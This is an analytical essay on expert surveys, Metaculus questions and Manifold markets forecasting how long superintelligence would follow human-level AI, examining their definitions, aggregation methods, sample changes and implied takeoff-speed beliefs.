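The median dates are 26 years apart, but the median researcher expects a gap of two years. Nobody forecast a 26-year gap, because the median date for human-level AI comes from B and the median date for superintelligence comes from C. Subtracting the mean dates would give the correct mean gap, a little over 14 years, but only if the same people answered both questions and nobody said "never". The Cybernews answers come in broad bands, some with no upper limit, so even the mean gap can't be calculated from them.

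The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of several hundred AI experts, along with superforecasters, who have unusually strong forecasting records, and members of the public. In April and May 2026 it asked the panel about AGI. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and costs no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

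Panelists gave the probability that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and the year they would expect this if it happened. The median expert gave 80% and the year 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster gave 80% and 2047. As in the February survey, the 26-year spread from 2039 to 2065 reflects uncertainty about when AGI will arrive, not a slow takeoff.

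An earlier round of the panel, run in November and December 2025, came closer to the subject because the Institute designed it around the possibility of an intelligence explosion. However, the questions described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concern scores on a hard programming test, the hiring of junior staff, the value of companies per employee and the construction of data centres. Several of these measures might change sharply if a feedback loop began, but none of them measures how long it would take to reach superintelligence. The Institute's summaries of the two rounds include no question about the time between human-level AI and superintelligence.

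Two smaller sources cover closely related questions. METR (2025), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, worked with the Institute on a pilot survey of eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters. They predicted how much AI progress would accelerate under several hypothetical conditions. These questions were conditional, like a gap question, but concerned a different outcome.

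The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, surveyed 111 American national security practitioners and policymakers between 30 April and 15 July 2026. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) quotes Mariami Tkeshelashvili, an author of the survey, as saying that most respondents expect AGI-like systems within a few years, "with artificial superintelligence following closely behind". That suggests a short gap, but "closely" might mean one year or five, and the statement could be based on separate estimates of the two dates rather than an estimate of the gap.

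### Sample or wording?

Müller and Bostrom asked all four groups the same question, so the difference between 90% among AGI attendees and 50% among top-cited researchers must come from who answered. It is too large to plausibly be chance. The other three groups gave 50%, 55% and 60%, and those differences might well be chance, since each group had between 26 and 43 responses.

Walsh found a similar effect on dates. In early 2017 he surveyed 200 authors from AI conferences and 101 robotics experts using Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI, though he did not repeat the gap question. The median date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2061 among the AI authors and 2065 among the robotics experts, compared with 2040 in the earlier survey. Readers of a news article about AI gave 2039. Well-publicised advances in AI between the surveys should, if anything, have led to earlier dates, so the later dates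 probably reflect a different mix of people.

The effect of wording on the gap is harder to isolate. Machine learning researchers in ESPAI's 2016 round gave medians of 10% and 50%, close to the 5% and 50% of Müller and Bostrom's top-cited researchers. This is some evidence that the change in wording had little net effect, but its separate effects may have cancelled out. ESPAI's HLMI is a higher starting point, which should shorten the gap, while its endpoint covers "all professions" rather than "most professions", which should lengthen it.

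In recent polls that ask only for dates, the answers probably depend a great deal on how each poll defines AGI. More than a fifth of the researchers Cybernews polled thought AGI already existed, while the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert put it in 2050. Cybernews asked about a well-trained person's ability across a range of tasks, and the Institute asked about better-than-90th-percentile work in every desk job. The two samples also differ, but experts and superforecasters on the Institute's panel, who answered the same question, were only three years apart.

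The survey of safety leaders differs from ESPAI in both sample and wording, and it is hard to separate their effects. The safety leaders' median date for automating more than 90% of jobs is 2033, 83 years before the ESPAI date of 2116 for automating every occupation. The last 10% of jobs could be by far the hardest to automate, and more than two years of progress separate the surveys. But people who think AGI is a century away are also less likely to make a career of preventing AI catastrophes, and so less likely to be at the meeting.

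Some definitions of AGI leave very little gap between it and superintelligence. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, told respondents that AGI meant AI systems better at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics than the best human scientists. Such a system would already be superhuman at designing its successor. The same view of how fast AI will improve could therefore lead a researcher to expect superintelligence one year after AGI as Field defines it and twenty years after AGI as Müller and Bostrom define it.

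## What do Metaculus forecasters and prediction markets expect?

In late October 2026, Metaculus forecasters expected the first superintelligent AI 28.1 months after weak AGI, according to the median of a community prediction with 357 forecasters. The quartiles were 8.45 and 117 months, so forecasters collectively put substantial probability on both a gap of a few months and one of more than a decade. Manifold users have also traded on the gap, but so few have done so that the prices carry little information.

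### The tests that start the clock

Both Metaculus gap questions measure the time from weak AGI, which Anthony defined in January 2020 in the question asking when it will arrive. A system has to pass four tests: a Turing test, a set of common-sense sentences, an SAT mathematics section and the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. The conditions on these tests make them stricter than they sound.

The sentences are Winograd schemas. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", a reader has to work out that "it" means the trophy, and changing "big" to "small" makes "it" mean the suitcase. The definition requires a robust version of this test, presumably so that a program can't score well by exploiting quirks in how people wrote the sentences. The mathematics section has to come from an SAT of about 2015 to 2020. Developers may train the system on only a limited number of past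 SAT papers, but can use other mathematics problems freely. In Montezuma's Revenge, the system has to learn from the images on the screen and use the standard controls.

A single system has to do all of this. The clause on this point, which software designer Andy Matuschak quotes in his online notes, requires the system to be integrated enough to explain its reasoning on an exam problem, for example, or to report its progress and identify objects while it plays the game. This excludes a set of specialised programs that share an interface. The requirement is not meant as an extra test of introspection.

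The Turing test must be one that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a contest in which judges held typed conversations with people and programs and tried to tell them apart. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) calls this the hardest of the four tests because it is the only adversarial one. Judges can press on any weakness they notice, whereas an exam's questions are fixed. Matuschak, writing at around the same time, was fairly confident that a specially trained version of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, could pass the first three tests, but he thought it ran too slowly to play the game in real time.

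More than three years later, on 26 October 2026, the weak AGI question was still open, so the countdown had not started. The question's median date was 3 September 2027. Its lower quartile was 23 September 2026, so about a quarter of the probability was on dates that had already passed. Some of that probably comes from old forecasts that nobody has updated, and some may come from people who think a qualifying system already exists and expect Metaculus to backdate the resolution.

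Somebody also has to run the tests, because the question is about a system that developers have devised, tested and publicly announced. A company with a very capable model has little reason to keep old SAT papers out of its training data or to test the model on a video game from 1984. The Turing test is especially awkward because its definition relies on the Loebner Prize. Five people forecast on Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), which Metaculus resolved as ambiguous. The 791 people who forecast on Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* gave it a 60% chance, with the middle half of forecasts between 40% and 75%. As of December 2024, that question was closed but unresolved.

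These difficulties affect the length of the gap. Suppose a system that could pass all four tests appears in early 2026, nobody demonstrates it until early 2028, and superintelligence arrives in early 2030. The gap is 24 months if Metaculus counts from the demonstration and 48 months if it counts from the first capable system. Two forecasters who agree on everything about the technology could give answers that differ by a factor of two if they interpret the question differently.

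### Where the clock stops

Metaculus question 9062, about the first superintelligent AI, has been open since December 2021. Its endpoint is an AI that matches the best humans at any task. Weak AGI has four concrete tests, but this endpoint has none, so Metaculus would have to decide case by case whether a system qualified.

Read literally, "any task" covers surgery and plumbing as well as mathematics, so the 28.1 months have to include the time needed to build robots as skilled as the best surgeons. Weak AGI doesn't need a body. A forecaster who expects software to improve extremely fast and robots to improve slowly should therefore give a long gap, while one who takes the question to be about intellectual work could reasonably give a short one. The question would be hard to resolve if a system were better than every mathematician but still worse than every plumber.

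According to Metaculus, Matthew Barnett opened the older question, number 4123, in May 2020. The interval being forecast ends with the first superintelligent oracle, which only has to answer questions and so needs no robots.

Forecasters who think superintelligence may never arrive can put probability above the top of each question's scale, which is 600 months (50 years) for the superintelligent AI and 360 months (30 years) for the oracle. An arrival in two hundred years would fall in the same range. If weak AGI arrived in September 2027 and no superintelligent AI had followed by September 2077, Metaculus could then resolve that question as "more than 600 months". The formal deadlines are much later. Forecasting on the superintelligent AI question closes in 2150, with resolution scheduled for 2200, and for the oracle the dates are 2200 and 2300.

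Both scales start at 0.033 months, about a day. In July 2025 the Metaculus community prediction gave a 1.2% chance that the first superintelligent AI would arrive within a day of weak AGI. That could happen if the first system to pass the four tests were already superintelligent. This becomes less far-fetched the longer developers go without running the tests, since the first system to pass them officially would then be much stronger than it needed to be.

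### How Metaculus combines the forecasts

A forecaster answers by shaping a probability curve with sliders, one for its centre and others for its width on each side. Forecasters can also combine several curves. For example, someone who thinks AI research will either accelerate rapidly within months or stall until robots catch up could put 60% on a curve centred around six months and 40% on another centred around fifteen years. The site shows the resulting median and quartiles as they move the sliders.

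For numerical questions like these, Metaculus takes a weighted average of the forecasters' distributions, whereas for yes-or-no questions it takes a weighted median of the forecasts. If three forecasters with equal weight put the chance of a gap under 24 months at 70%, 50% and 9%, the combined chance is the average, 43%. Metaculus does the same for every other length, and the published median is the length at which the combined chance reaches 50%. Because of this averaging, the published quartiles reflect both each forecaster's own uncertainty and the disagreement between forecasters.

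Metaculus uses only each person's latest forecast. It orders these from oldest to newest and gives the nth a weight proportional to e<sup>√n</sup>. With 357 forecasters, the newest forecast counts about 250 times as much as the middle one, and the newest 25 or so carry half of the total weight. This lets the combined forecast respond quickly to news, but it also means that the 28.1-month figure mostly reflects the few dozen people who forecast most recently.

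Metaculus also has a group of professional forecasters, who did not make the 28.1-month estimate. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* distinguishes them from the crowd behind the community prediction.

### The latest distributions

| | First superintelligent AI | First superintelligent oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Latest median | 28.1 months (October 2026) | 22.4 months (October 2025) |
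| Quartiles at that date | 8.45 and 117 months | 5.02 and 159 months |
| Forecasters at that date | 357 | 240 |
| Share above the top of the scale | 12.1% above 600 months (July 2025) | 14.6% above 360 months (early 2025) |
| Share under one day | 1.2% (July 2025) | 3.1% (early 2025) |

If weak AGI arrived on its median date in September 2027, the forecast for the first superintelligent AI would have a lower quartile of May 2028, a median of January 2030 and an upper quartile of June 2037. Half of the probability is on gaps less than a third as long or more than four times as long as the median gap, so a government that planned only for the median would be badly wrong about half the time.

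In July 2025, Metaculus forecasters put a quarter of their probability on gaps of more than ten years, and nearly half of that quarter on gaps of more than fifty years, including never. If they doubted only the speed of progress, more of the probability would probably fall between ten and fifty years. The large share beyond fifty suggests that some forecasters doubt that a machine will ever meet the "any task" standard, or that Metaculus will ever agree that one has.

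January 2030 is still about ten months before the median date for the more demanding "general AI system", which is 8 November 2030. That mismatch has shrunk from roughly three years in October 2025.

Other questions on the site are about the world five years after AGI. The gap forecast implies that superintelligence would probably exist by then, with a chance of about 63% if the probability between the forecast's median and upper quartile is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. Yet the median forecast for the world's average annual economic growth at that point was 7.41%, with quartiles of 3.38% and 11.6%. At 7.41% a year, the economy would double in a little under ten years, compared with about 23 years at the recent norm of about 3%. That growth would be extraordinary, but much slower than many people would expect from machines as good as the best humans at everything.

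Only 35 people answered the growth question, and they may have had the more demanding general AI system in mind when they read "AGI". They may also expect companies to take years to put such machines to work. Forecasters expected a bigger change in employment. The median forecast for the share of Americans with a job was 39.7%, down from roughly 60% today, though only 28 people answered and the quartiles were 17.7% and 55.6%.

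### Why the oracle comes sooner

The oracle's median was about ten months shorter in October 2025, and the obvious reason is that an oracle only has to answer questions. It can qualify by giving superhuman answers about medicine without being able to perform surgery, so slow progress in robotics doesn't delay it. An AI company could also build one by improving the kind of system it already sells.

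The quartiles fit this explanation less well. The lower quartile was shorter for the oracle, at 5.02 months against 9.46, but the upper quartile was longer, at 159 months against 135. An AI that can do any human task as well as the best humans can also answer questions that well, so the oracle should arrive no later, and its median and both quartiles should be shorter, unless forecasters thought a superintelligent oracle had to be far better than the best human experts, a higher bar than the other question sets for each task. If they did not, at least part of the difference between the two forecasts comes from who answered and when.

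The older question, about an oracle, also attracts much less attention. Between late 2024 and October 2025, its number of forecasters on Metaculus rose from 231 to 240, while the number on the superintelligent AI question rose from 283 to 332. Since the newest forecasts have the most weight, a handful of people could have moved the oracle question's quartiles a long way. The forecasts support the view that a question-answering superintelligence would come first, but the figure of ten months is much less reliable.

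### Manifold's markets

The Manifold market on whether superintelligence will arrive within six months of AGI depends on user polls because its creator wanted to avoid one person's arbitrary criteria. A monthly poll asks whether weak AGI exists, but it doesn't define AGI beyond a note that a weak system need not be able to manipulate the physical world. A second poll, planned to start in September 2024, uses nearly identical wording to ask about weak superintelligence.

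The market counts from the first month in which more users vote yes than no on AGI. If that month were March, the market would resolve to yes only if the superintelligence poll also reached a majority by September. When the market opened, a third of respondents already thought weak AGI existed, and the trend, if extended, would have reached a majority in February 2025.

This avoids Metaculus' problem with a prize that nobody awards, but it creates others. Anyone on the site can vote, so a poll can reach a majority because different people voted that month. Users might also raise their standard for "superintelligence" as machines improve, which would lengthen the measured gap even if the technology advanced at a steady pace. If the superintelligence poll reaches a majority before the AGI poll does, which the creator calls a contradiction, the market would resolve to yes, so confused voters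 would count as evidence for a fast takeoff.

Manifold's market *When will a fast take-off scenario occur?* requires two things to happen within six months of the first AGI: superintelligence is created, and a superintelligence causes significant and disruptive social, political or environmental change. General consensus decides whether a system counts as AGI. In February 2026, the prices were 8% for "Before 2027", 20% for "Before 2030" and 84% for "After 2030 / Never".

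These prices depend on when AGI arrives as well as how quickly superintelligence follows, so none of them is the probability of a short gap. "Before 2030" pays out only if AGI arrives by then, superintelligence follows within six months and the disruption happens. If traders thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving in time, a price of 20% would imply a 40% chance of a fast take-off once it did. If they thought AGI was 90% likely, the same price would imply only 22%. "After 2030 / Never" covers both a fast take-off in 2045 and a gap of twenty years.

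On Metaculus, the chance of a gap of six months or less must be under 25%, because the lower quartile is 8.45 months. It's probably around 20%. Manifold's figure seems close to that, but this doesn't show that the two groups agree, because the Manifold figure also depends on AGI arriving before 2030 and requires visible disruption, while the Metaculus figure measures the gap from weak AGI, a lower bar.

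The Manifold price also comes from very few people. By February 2026, about 20 traders had traded a total of roughly 1,700 mana, the site's play money, or about 85 each. In early 2025, when the market had 16 traders, "Before 2030" was priced at 42% and "After 2030 / Never" at 76%. These prices added up to 118%, although they should total at most 100% because only one of the two outcomes can happen.

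A trader could have profited from that by betting against both options. The bets would have cost 58 and 24 mana, 82 in total, and at least one was certain to pay 100. But the trader might have had to wait five years for a gain of about 22%, and buying would have moved the prices and reduced that gain. By February 2026 the total had fallen to 104%, so somebody had either corrected most of the error or changed their mind. Manifold advertises that its forecasts are on average within four percentage points of the true probability, but that average covers all its markets, and the two prices in this one added up to 18 points too much.

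## How did the answers move after 2022?

After 2022, forecast dates for human-level AI moved much earlier, but estimates of the gap between it and superintelligence changed far less. In ESPAI, researchers' 50% date for HLMI moved 17 or 18 years earlier between the 2022 and 2024 rounds, but their median answers about the gap were the same in 2023 as in 2022. On Metaculus, the median gap between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI fell from 42.2 months in November 2024 to 28.1 in October 2026, but a few dozen people could account for the whole drop.

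### Researchers' dates and researchers' gaps

| Round | 50% chance of HLMI by | Years away at the time | Median chance of vastly better machines within two years | Within thirty years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 10% | 50% |
| 2022 | 2059 or 2060 | 37 or 38 | 10% | 60% |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 10% | 60% |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 | – | – |

The dates come from Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site whose account of the 2024 round has no gap medians. Portfolio gives 2059 for 2022, while Grace and colleagues put the 2023 date 13 years earlier than the 2022 date, which makes the 2022 date 2060. A one-year difference is not surprising. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that each respondent supplies three pairs of a year and a probability, and an analyst has to fit a curve to each person's pairs and then combine the curves. Both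 steps involve judgement. The gap medians don't need this processing, because AI Impacts only has to find the middle answer.

Researchers also moved their forecasts for full automation of labor (FAOL) earlier. The year by which they gave it a 50% chance was 2164 in 2022 and 2116 in 2023, the latter reported by AI Impacts from 774 responses. Portfolio gives 2098 for 2024.

The gap medians changed once, when the thirty-year figure rose from 50% to 60% between 2016 and 2022. The HLMI date barely moved over those six years. It then moved 13 years earlier in a single year, while neither gap median changed. If the same news had changed both sets of answers, they should have moved at the same time.

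### Should the gap have moved with the date?

A researcher can expect HLMI sooner than before without changing their estimate of the gap between HLMI and superintelligence. If they now think HLMI requires less progress than they had assumed, they have learned nothing about the gap. But if they now think progress is faster than they had assumed, they should expect a shorter gap too.

AI researchers in 2023 might have decided that existing systems were further along than they had realised, or that the whole field was moving faster. Only the second conclusion would give them a reason to shorten their estimates of the time from human-level AI to superintelligence.

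Even then, the answers should change only a little. In 2022 researchers put HLMI about 38 years away. A year later it should have been 37 years away, but they put it 24 years away. If the whole difference came from faster progress, the field was moving about one and a half times as fast as they had thought, so two years after HLMI would bring as much progress as they had previously expected from three. Someone who said 10% for two years and 60% for thirty, and whose probability rises evenly in between, would have said about 12% for three years. They should now say 12% for two years, which most people would round to 10%.

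The thirty-year answer should move more, because thirty years would now bring as much progress as 46 did before. If this person put most of the remaining 40% on superintelligence never arriving, the answer would hardly change, but if they put most of it on a slightly later arrival, the answer might rise to 70% or 80%. The unchanged 60% is therefore mild evidence that researchers did not expect faster progress after HLMI, while the unchanged 10% is very weak evidence either way.

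### Round numbers

Researchers may also have no settled view of the gap and write down a familiar number to express "unlikely" or "more likely than not". Survey respondents tend to give round numbers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that in the 2016 survey, the median answers for when FAOL would reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance were 50, 100 and 200 years.

When people answer in round numbers, a small shift in answers can also make the median jump. This seems to have happened with ESPAI's question about human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Between 2023 and 2024 the median answer doubled from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose only from about 16% to 18.3%. In 2024 AI Impacts also pooled the answers to three versions of the question, and 51% of the 1,489 respondents gave 10% or more. If one or two more people in every hundred had answered below 10%, the pooled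 median would have been lower, probably 5%. The median for the two-year gap could be just as sensitive to a few answers, and the published medians would not show it.

*AI Impacts Survey*, a commentary on the 2023 round, calls the 10% too strange to be a considered answer. Its argument is that HLMI already does everything better than people and works in a completely different way, so HLMI is unlikely to be better by only a little. On this view, AI is vastly better than humans as soon as HLMI exists, and a 10% chance of that two years later "simply makes zero sense".

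The 10% answer is only weak evidence that respondents were careless. The commentary is probably right about most tasks, since machines won't overtake people at everything on the same day and should be far ahead at many tasks by the time they overtake people at the last one. But the question covers *all* professions, including whichever one machines had only just learned to do, so a researcher could think hard about it and still say 10%.

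The companion question about the argument for an intelligence explosion can show small changes in opinion, because the share of respondents in each answer band can move by a point or two. The share who thought the argument likely or quite likely to be correct was 29% in 2016, 33% in 2022 and 29% in 2023. With 300 to 400 respondents in each of the last two rounds, chance alone could easily produce a four-point difference. Researchers' views on the main argument for a short gap therefore seem to have been fairly stable, even from 2022 to 2023, when their HLMI date came 13 years closer. This is the best evidence that the gap medians reflect real stability and not only habit, although rating an argument isn't the same as estimating a length of time.

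### A changing sample

The rounds also reached different people, partly because the organisers added four venues in 2023. For the 2024 round, which AI Impacts published as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, they wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses. This was a 10% response rate, down from 15% in 2023. They then removed people they had invited by mistake, which left 1,580.

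According to Portfolio, the organisers think the sample probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because these companies have published less and less at the six venues. If those researchers expect the shortest gaps and more of them drop out of the sample each year, the median could stay at 10% even if everyone in the field was coming to expect a shorter gap. Nobody has shown that company researchers do expect shorter gaps. If they expect HLMI sooner, the same dropout should also have pushed the HLMI date later, but the date came closer.

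### The Metaculus readings

Both Metaculus gap questions were open by the end of 2021, but the gap forecasts in the table start in November 2024, so they can't show whether forecasters changed their minds when ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. The gaps are in months, with quartiles in brackets, and the last two columns give median arrival dates.

| Date of reading | Gap to first superintelligent AI | Gap to superintelligent oracle | Weak AGI | General AI system |
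|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2022 | – | – | 2028 | 2040 |
| 23 November 2024 | 42.2 (12.1–142) | 19.7 | 2 October 2027 | – |
| Late December 2024 | – | 19.7 (4.5–119) | 11 December 2026 | – |
| February or March 2025 | – | 19.1 (5.0–98) | – | – |
| 4 July 2025 | 29.9 (8.2–120) | – | – | – |
| Late October 2025 | 32.8 (9.5–135) | 22.4 (5.0–159) | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| 17 November 2025 | – | 21.2 | – | – |
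| 26 July 2026 | – | – | 23 August 2028 | October 2032 |
| Late October 2026 | 28.1 (8.5–117) | – | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

The date for the general AI system, the more demanding of the two, only moved earlier, from 2040 to 2030 in four years. The date for weak AGI went back and forth. On Anthony's question, it moved ten months earlier in about four weeks at the end of 2024, was back in the autumn of 2027 by October 2025, and had moved later, to August 2028, by the following July. Three months after that, it was almost a year earlier again.

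The forecast dates for weak AGI look less erratic when converted to waiting times. Forecasters expected to wait about 24 months at the end of 2024, about 23 months in October 2025 and about 25 months in July 2026, so the date moved later by roughly a day for every day that passed. By late October 2026 the expected wait had fallen to about ten months.

Forecasts of the gap to superintelligent AI did not follow the same pattern. The Metaculus forecast fell from 42.2 months in November 2024 to 29.9 months in July 2025. It rose by about three months that autumn, when forecasters still expected to wait about two years for weak AGI. Over the next year it fell by less than five months, while the expected wait for weak AGI more than halved.

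These changes are also small next to the uncertainty. The upper quartile of the November 2024 forecast was nearly twelve times the lower quartile. The largest fall, from 42.2 to 29.9 months, was about a seventh of that range on a log scale, which I used because the forecasts are so lopsided. Someone who had planned for the whole range in 2024 would have had little reason to change their plans.

The two gap forecasts also moved in opposite directions between November 2024 and October 2025. The median for superintelligent AI fell by more than nine months, while the median for the oracle rose by almost three months. If forecasters had learned that AI research was accelerating, both should have fallen, because a faster feedback loop would bring forward any kind of superintelligence. Good news about robots might explain why only the first fell, since an oracle doesn't need a body, but it would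 not explain why the oracle median rose.

### New forecasters and old forecasts

The movements make more sense as the effect of a few new forecasters joining. Between November 2024 and July 2025, the number of forecasters on the superintelligent AI question rose from 283 to 320. Under Metaculus' weighting, the newest 37 of 320 forecasts have about two thirds of the total weight. If everyone else kept their forecasts unchanged, the 37 newcomers would have needed a combined median of about 25 months to bring the aggregate down to 29.9 months.

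To account for the changes in the next two periods on their own, the 12 people who joined between July and October 2025 would have needed a median of about 41 months, and the 25 who joined over the following year a median of about 24 months. These figures are rough because they assume that each group spread its probability about as widely as the existing crowd. Groups this small could differ by that much without any change in what forecasters in general believe, so new arrivals alone could explain every movement in the table's second column.

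One person could have caused some of the changes on the oracle question. The newest of 240 forecasts carries about 3.5% of the weight, so removing it could move the median by up to about two months. Between late October and 17 November 2025, the number of forecasters on Metaculus fell from 240 to 239, presumably because somebody withdrew, and the median fell from 22.4 to 21.2 months. The upper quartile is just as easy to move. It was 119 months in December 2024 with 231 forecasters, 98 months with 233, and 159 months with 240.

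The fourth explanation is that most forecasters never came back to revise their forecasts. The clearest sign is also on the oracle question. Its median was 19.7 months on both 23 November and 26 December 2024, while the median date for weak AGI came ten months closer. It is more likely that hardly anyone opened the page than that forecasters went back to it, considered the same news and decided it didn't affect the gap.

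It is easy to leave a forecast of the time between weak AGI and superintelligence unchanged, because it can't be checked until weak AGI arrives. A prediction that weak AGI would arrive in 2025 now looks wrong because the date has passed. But the 30 months in a 2021 prediction that superintelligence would follow weak AGI by that long haven't started, and the prediction will look just as sensible in 2030 if weak AGI still hasn't arrived.

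Metaculus' weighting only partly corrects for this, because it depends on the order of the forecasts and not on their age. If nobody forecast for a year, the newest forecasts would still count most, even though they would be at least a year old. The aggregate therefore reflects recent opinion on a busy question but can be out of date on a quiet one.

At least one forecaster probably revised a forecast between 28 and 30 October 2025, because the median for superintelligent AI rose from 32.6 to 32.8 months while the number of forecasters was 332 on both days.

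### Data that could separate the explanations

Metaculus records who forecast what and when so that it can score people. An analyst could use these records to take only the people who had forecast on the superintelligent AI question by November 2024 and recalculate their median at each later date. If that median stayed near 42 months while the published figure fell to 28, new forecasters would explain the fall. If it fell as well, the earlier forecasters must have changed their minds.

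The histories would also show how old each forecast is. A 2022 forecast that was never updated is not evidence of what the forecaster believed in 2026. A forecaster who moved the date for weak AGI several times but kept the same forecast for the gap is much better evidence of a stable belief. About 1,700 people had forecast on weak AGI by October 2025 and only 332 on the gap, so it would be worth checking first how many forecast on both.

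For ESPAI, the most useful data are the answers of people who took part in both 2016 and 2022 and got the same questions each time, because the median can stay the same while individual answers change. Suppose five researchers answered 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% in 2016 and, in the same order, 20%, 40%, 5%, 1% and 10% in 2022. The median is 10% both times, but all five changed their answer, most of them by a lot. That would suggest that they were making up a number on the day. If most of them had given nearly the same answer both times, the stable median would reflect stable views, or at least a consistent habit in how each person answers.

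This comparison is seriously limited because it ends in 2022, before the big change in the HLMI date. Many researchers publish every year, so some of the same people probably also answered in 2023 and 2024. If AI Impacts can link their answers, it could check whether those who changed their HLMI date most also changed their view of the gap. But only about one in ten respondents got the gap question in 2023, so there may be very few people to compare.

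Even a perfect panel couldn't show whether an answer reflects a belief or a habit, since a person who always writes 10% for "unlikely" is as consistent as one who has worked it out. AI Impacts could test this with a small experiment, asking a random half of respondents about two years after HLMI and the other half about five years. People with a real view of the gap should give a higher probability for five years. If both halves gave a median of 10%, respondents would be reacting to the phrase "within a few years" and not to the number. The organisers could also use a question from the 2016 round about how much people had thought about when HLMI would be developed, to see whether those who had thought about it a lot gave different answers about the gap.

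The Forecasting Research Institute already surveys the same panel of experts and superforecasters repeatedly, which avoids the problem of a changing sample. If it asked about the gap between human-level AI and superintelligence in two successive rounds, the answers would show directly whether individuals had changed their minds.

Events since the last Metaculus reading may provide another test. On 5 November 2026, METR published a report on AI development at Anthropic, where four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks. They concluded that progress, measured by scores on well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because AI models were helping with the work. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a sharp change in mood among people who worry about AI takeover. Ajeya Cotra of METR said that some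 evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year".

The evidence is hard for outsiders to judge because Anthropic redacted the most important parts. Mother Jones also reports that most people in this community still think the extreme risks are a few years away. But Anthropic's report is about the feedback loop, so it bears on the gap more directly than most AI news. About 25 new or revised forecasts could replace half of the weight in the Metaculus aggregate, so the median could fall within weeks if forecasters find the report convincing. If it stays near 28 months, the number of people who revised their forecasts in November will show whether they considered the report and rejected it or never returned to the question.

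## What do the answers imply about beliefs on takeoff speed?

On a common scale, Metaculus forecasters seem far more likely than AI researchers to expect a fast takeoff. In July 2025 they collectively gave about a 46% chance that superintelligence would follow weak AGI within two years, and about 84% within thirty. The median researcher gives 10% and 60% for the same periods after HLMI. Converted into a median gap, the researchers' answers suggest 17 to 19 years, compared with two and a half years on Metaculus.

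Both comparisons require converting one group's answers into the other's form, which is fairly safe. They also depend on the much shakier assumption that the two groups were answering similar questions.

### From months to percentages

Metaculus's July 2025 forecast of the gap between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI gave a 1.2% chance that the gap would be under 0.033 months (about a day), 25% that it would be under 8.15 months, 50% under 29.9 months (about 2.5 years), 75% under 120 months (10 years) and 87.9% under 600 months (50 years).

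The share at or below two years has to be interpolated, because 24 months falls between the lower quartile of 8.15 months and the median of 29.9 months. The possible gaps run from a day to more than fifty years, so it makes sense to interpolate on a log scale, where going from 10 months to 20 is as big a step as going from 100 to 200. On that scale, 24 months is 83% of the way from the lower quartile to the median. That adds about 21 percentage points to the lower quartile's 25%, for a total of 46%.

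Interpolating on a logarithmic scale between 75% at 120 months (the upper quartile) and 87.9% at 600 months (the top of the scale) gives 84% at 30 years. Thirty years, or 360 months, is 68% of the way between those two points on a log scale, and 68% of the 12.9-point difference is added to 75%.

Interpolating on an ordinary scale gives 43% and 81%, so the choice of method changes the results by only about three points. The Metaculus question about a superintelligent oracle also allows a check without interpolation, because its scale ends at exactly 360 months. In early 2025, forecasters put 14.6% of their probability above that, which leaves 85% within thirty years.

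| Forecast | Within one year | Within two years | Within thirty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, superintelligent AI, November 2024 | 25% | 39% | 84% |
| Metaculus, superintelligent AI, July 2025 | 32% | 46% | 84% |
| Metaculus, superintelligent oracle, early 2025 | 41% | 54% | 85% |
| Median researcher, ESPAI 2023 | – | 10% | 60% |

The first row uses the quartiles that Metaculus published in November 2024, when the median was 42.2 months. By July 2025 the median had fallen by a year, but the chance within thirty years was the same. The October 2026 quartiles give a 47% chance within two years, so this forecast has hardly changed since July 2025.

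### From percentages to months

ESPAI gives only two points, 10% at two years and 60% at thirty, so the 50% point has to be interpolated. A straight line between the two points on a log time scale reaches 50% at about 17.5 years (2 × 15<sup>0.8</sup>, since thirty years is 15 times two years and 50% is four fifths of the way from 10% to 60%). A bell curve on the log scale through the same points gives about 19 years, and a straight line on an ordinary scale gives about 24.

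The exact figure is sensitive to small changes in the answers. In 2016 the median researcher gave a 50% chance of superintelligence within thirty years of human-level AI, which makes the median gap thirty years without fitting a curve. The rise to 60% in 2022 cut the implied gap by more than ten years, though a few answers near the middle could have caused it. It is safer to conclude that the researchers' median gap is much longer than two and a half years, because the median researcher gave only a 10% chance of superintelligence within two years.

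### Two medians are not one person

Both conversions treat the researchers' medians as if one person held them, and perhaps nobody does. Suppose three researchers answered as follows:

| | Within two years | Within thirty years | Between two and thirty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher A | 1% | 90% | 89 points |
| Researcher B | 10% | 20% | 10 points |
| Researcher C | 25% | 60% | 35 points |
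| Median | 10% | 60% | 35 points |

The medians match ESPAI's, but none of the three gave both 10% and 60%. Subtracting one median from the other suggests that the typical researcher puts a 50% probability on a gap of two to thirty years, but the median probability among the three is 35%. Anyone with AI Impacts' anonymised answers could avoid this problem by fitting a curve to each person's pair of percentages.

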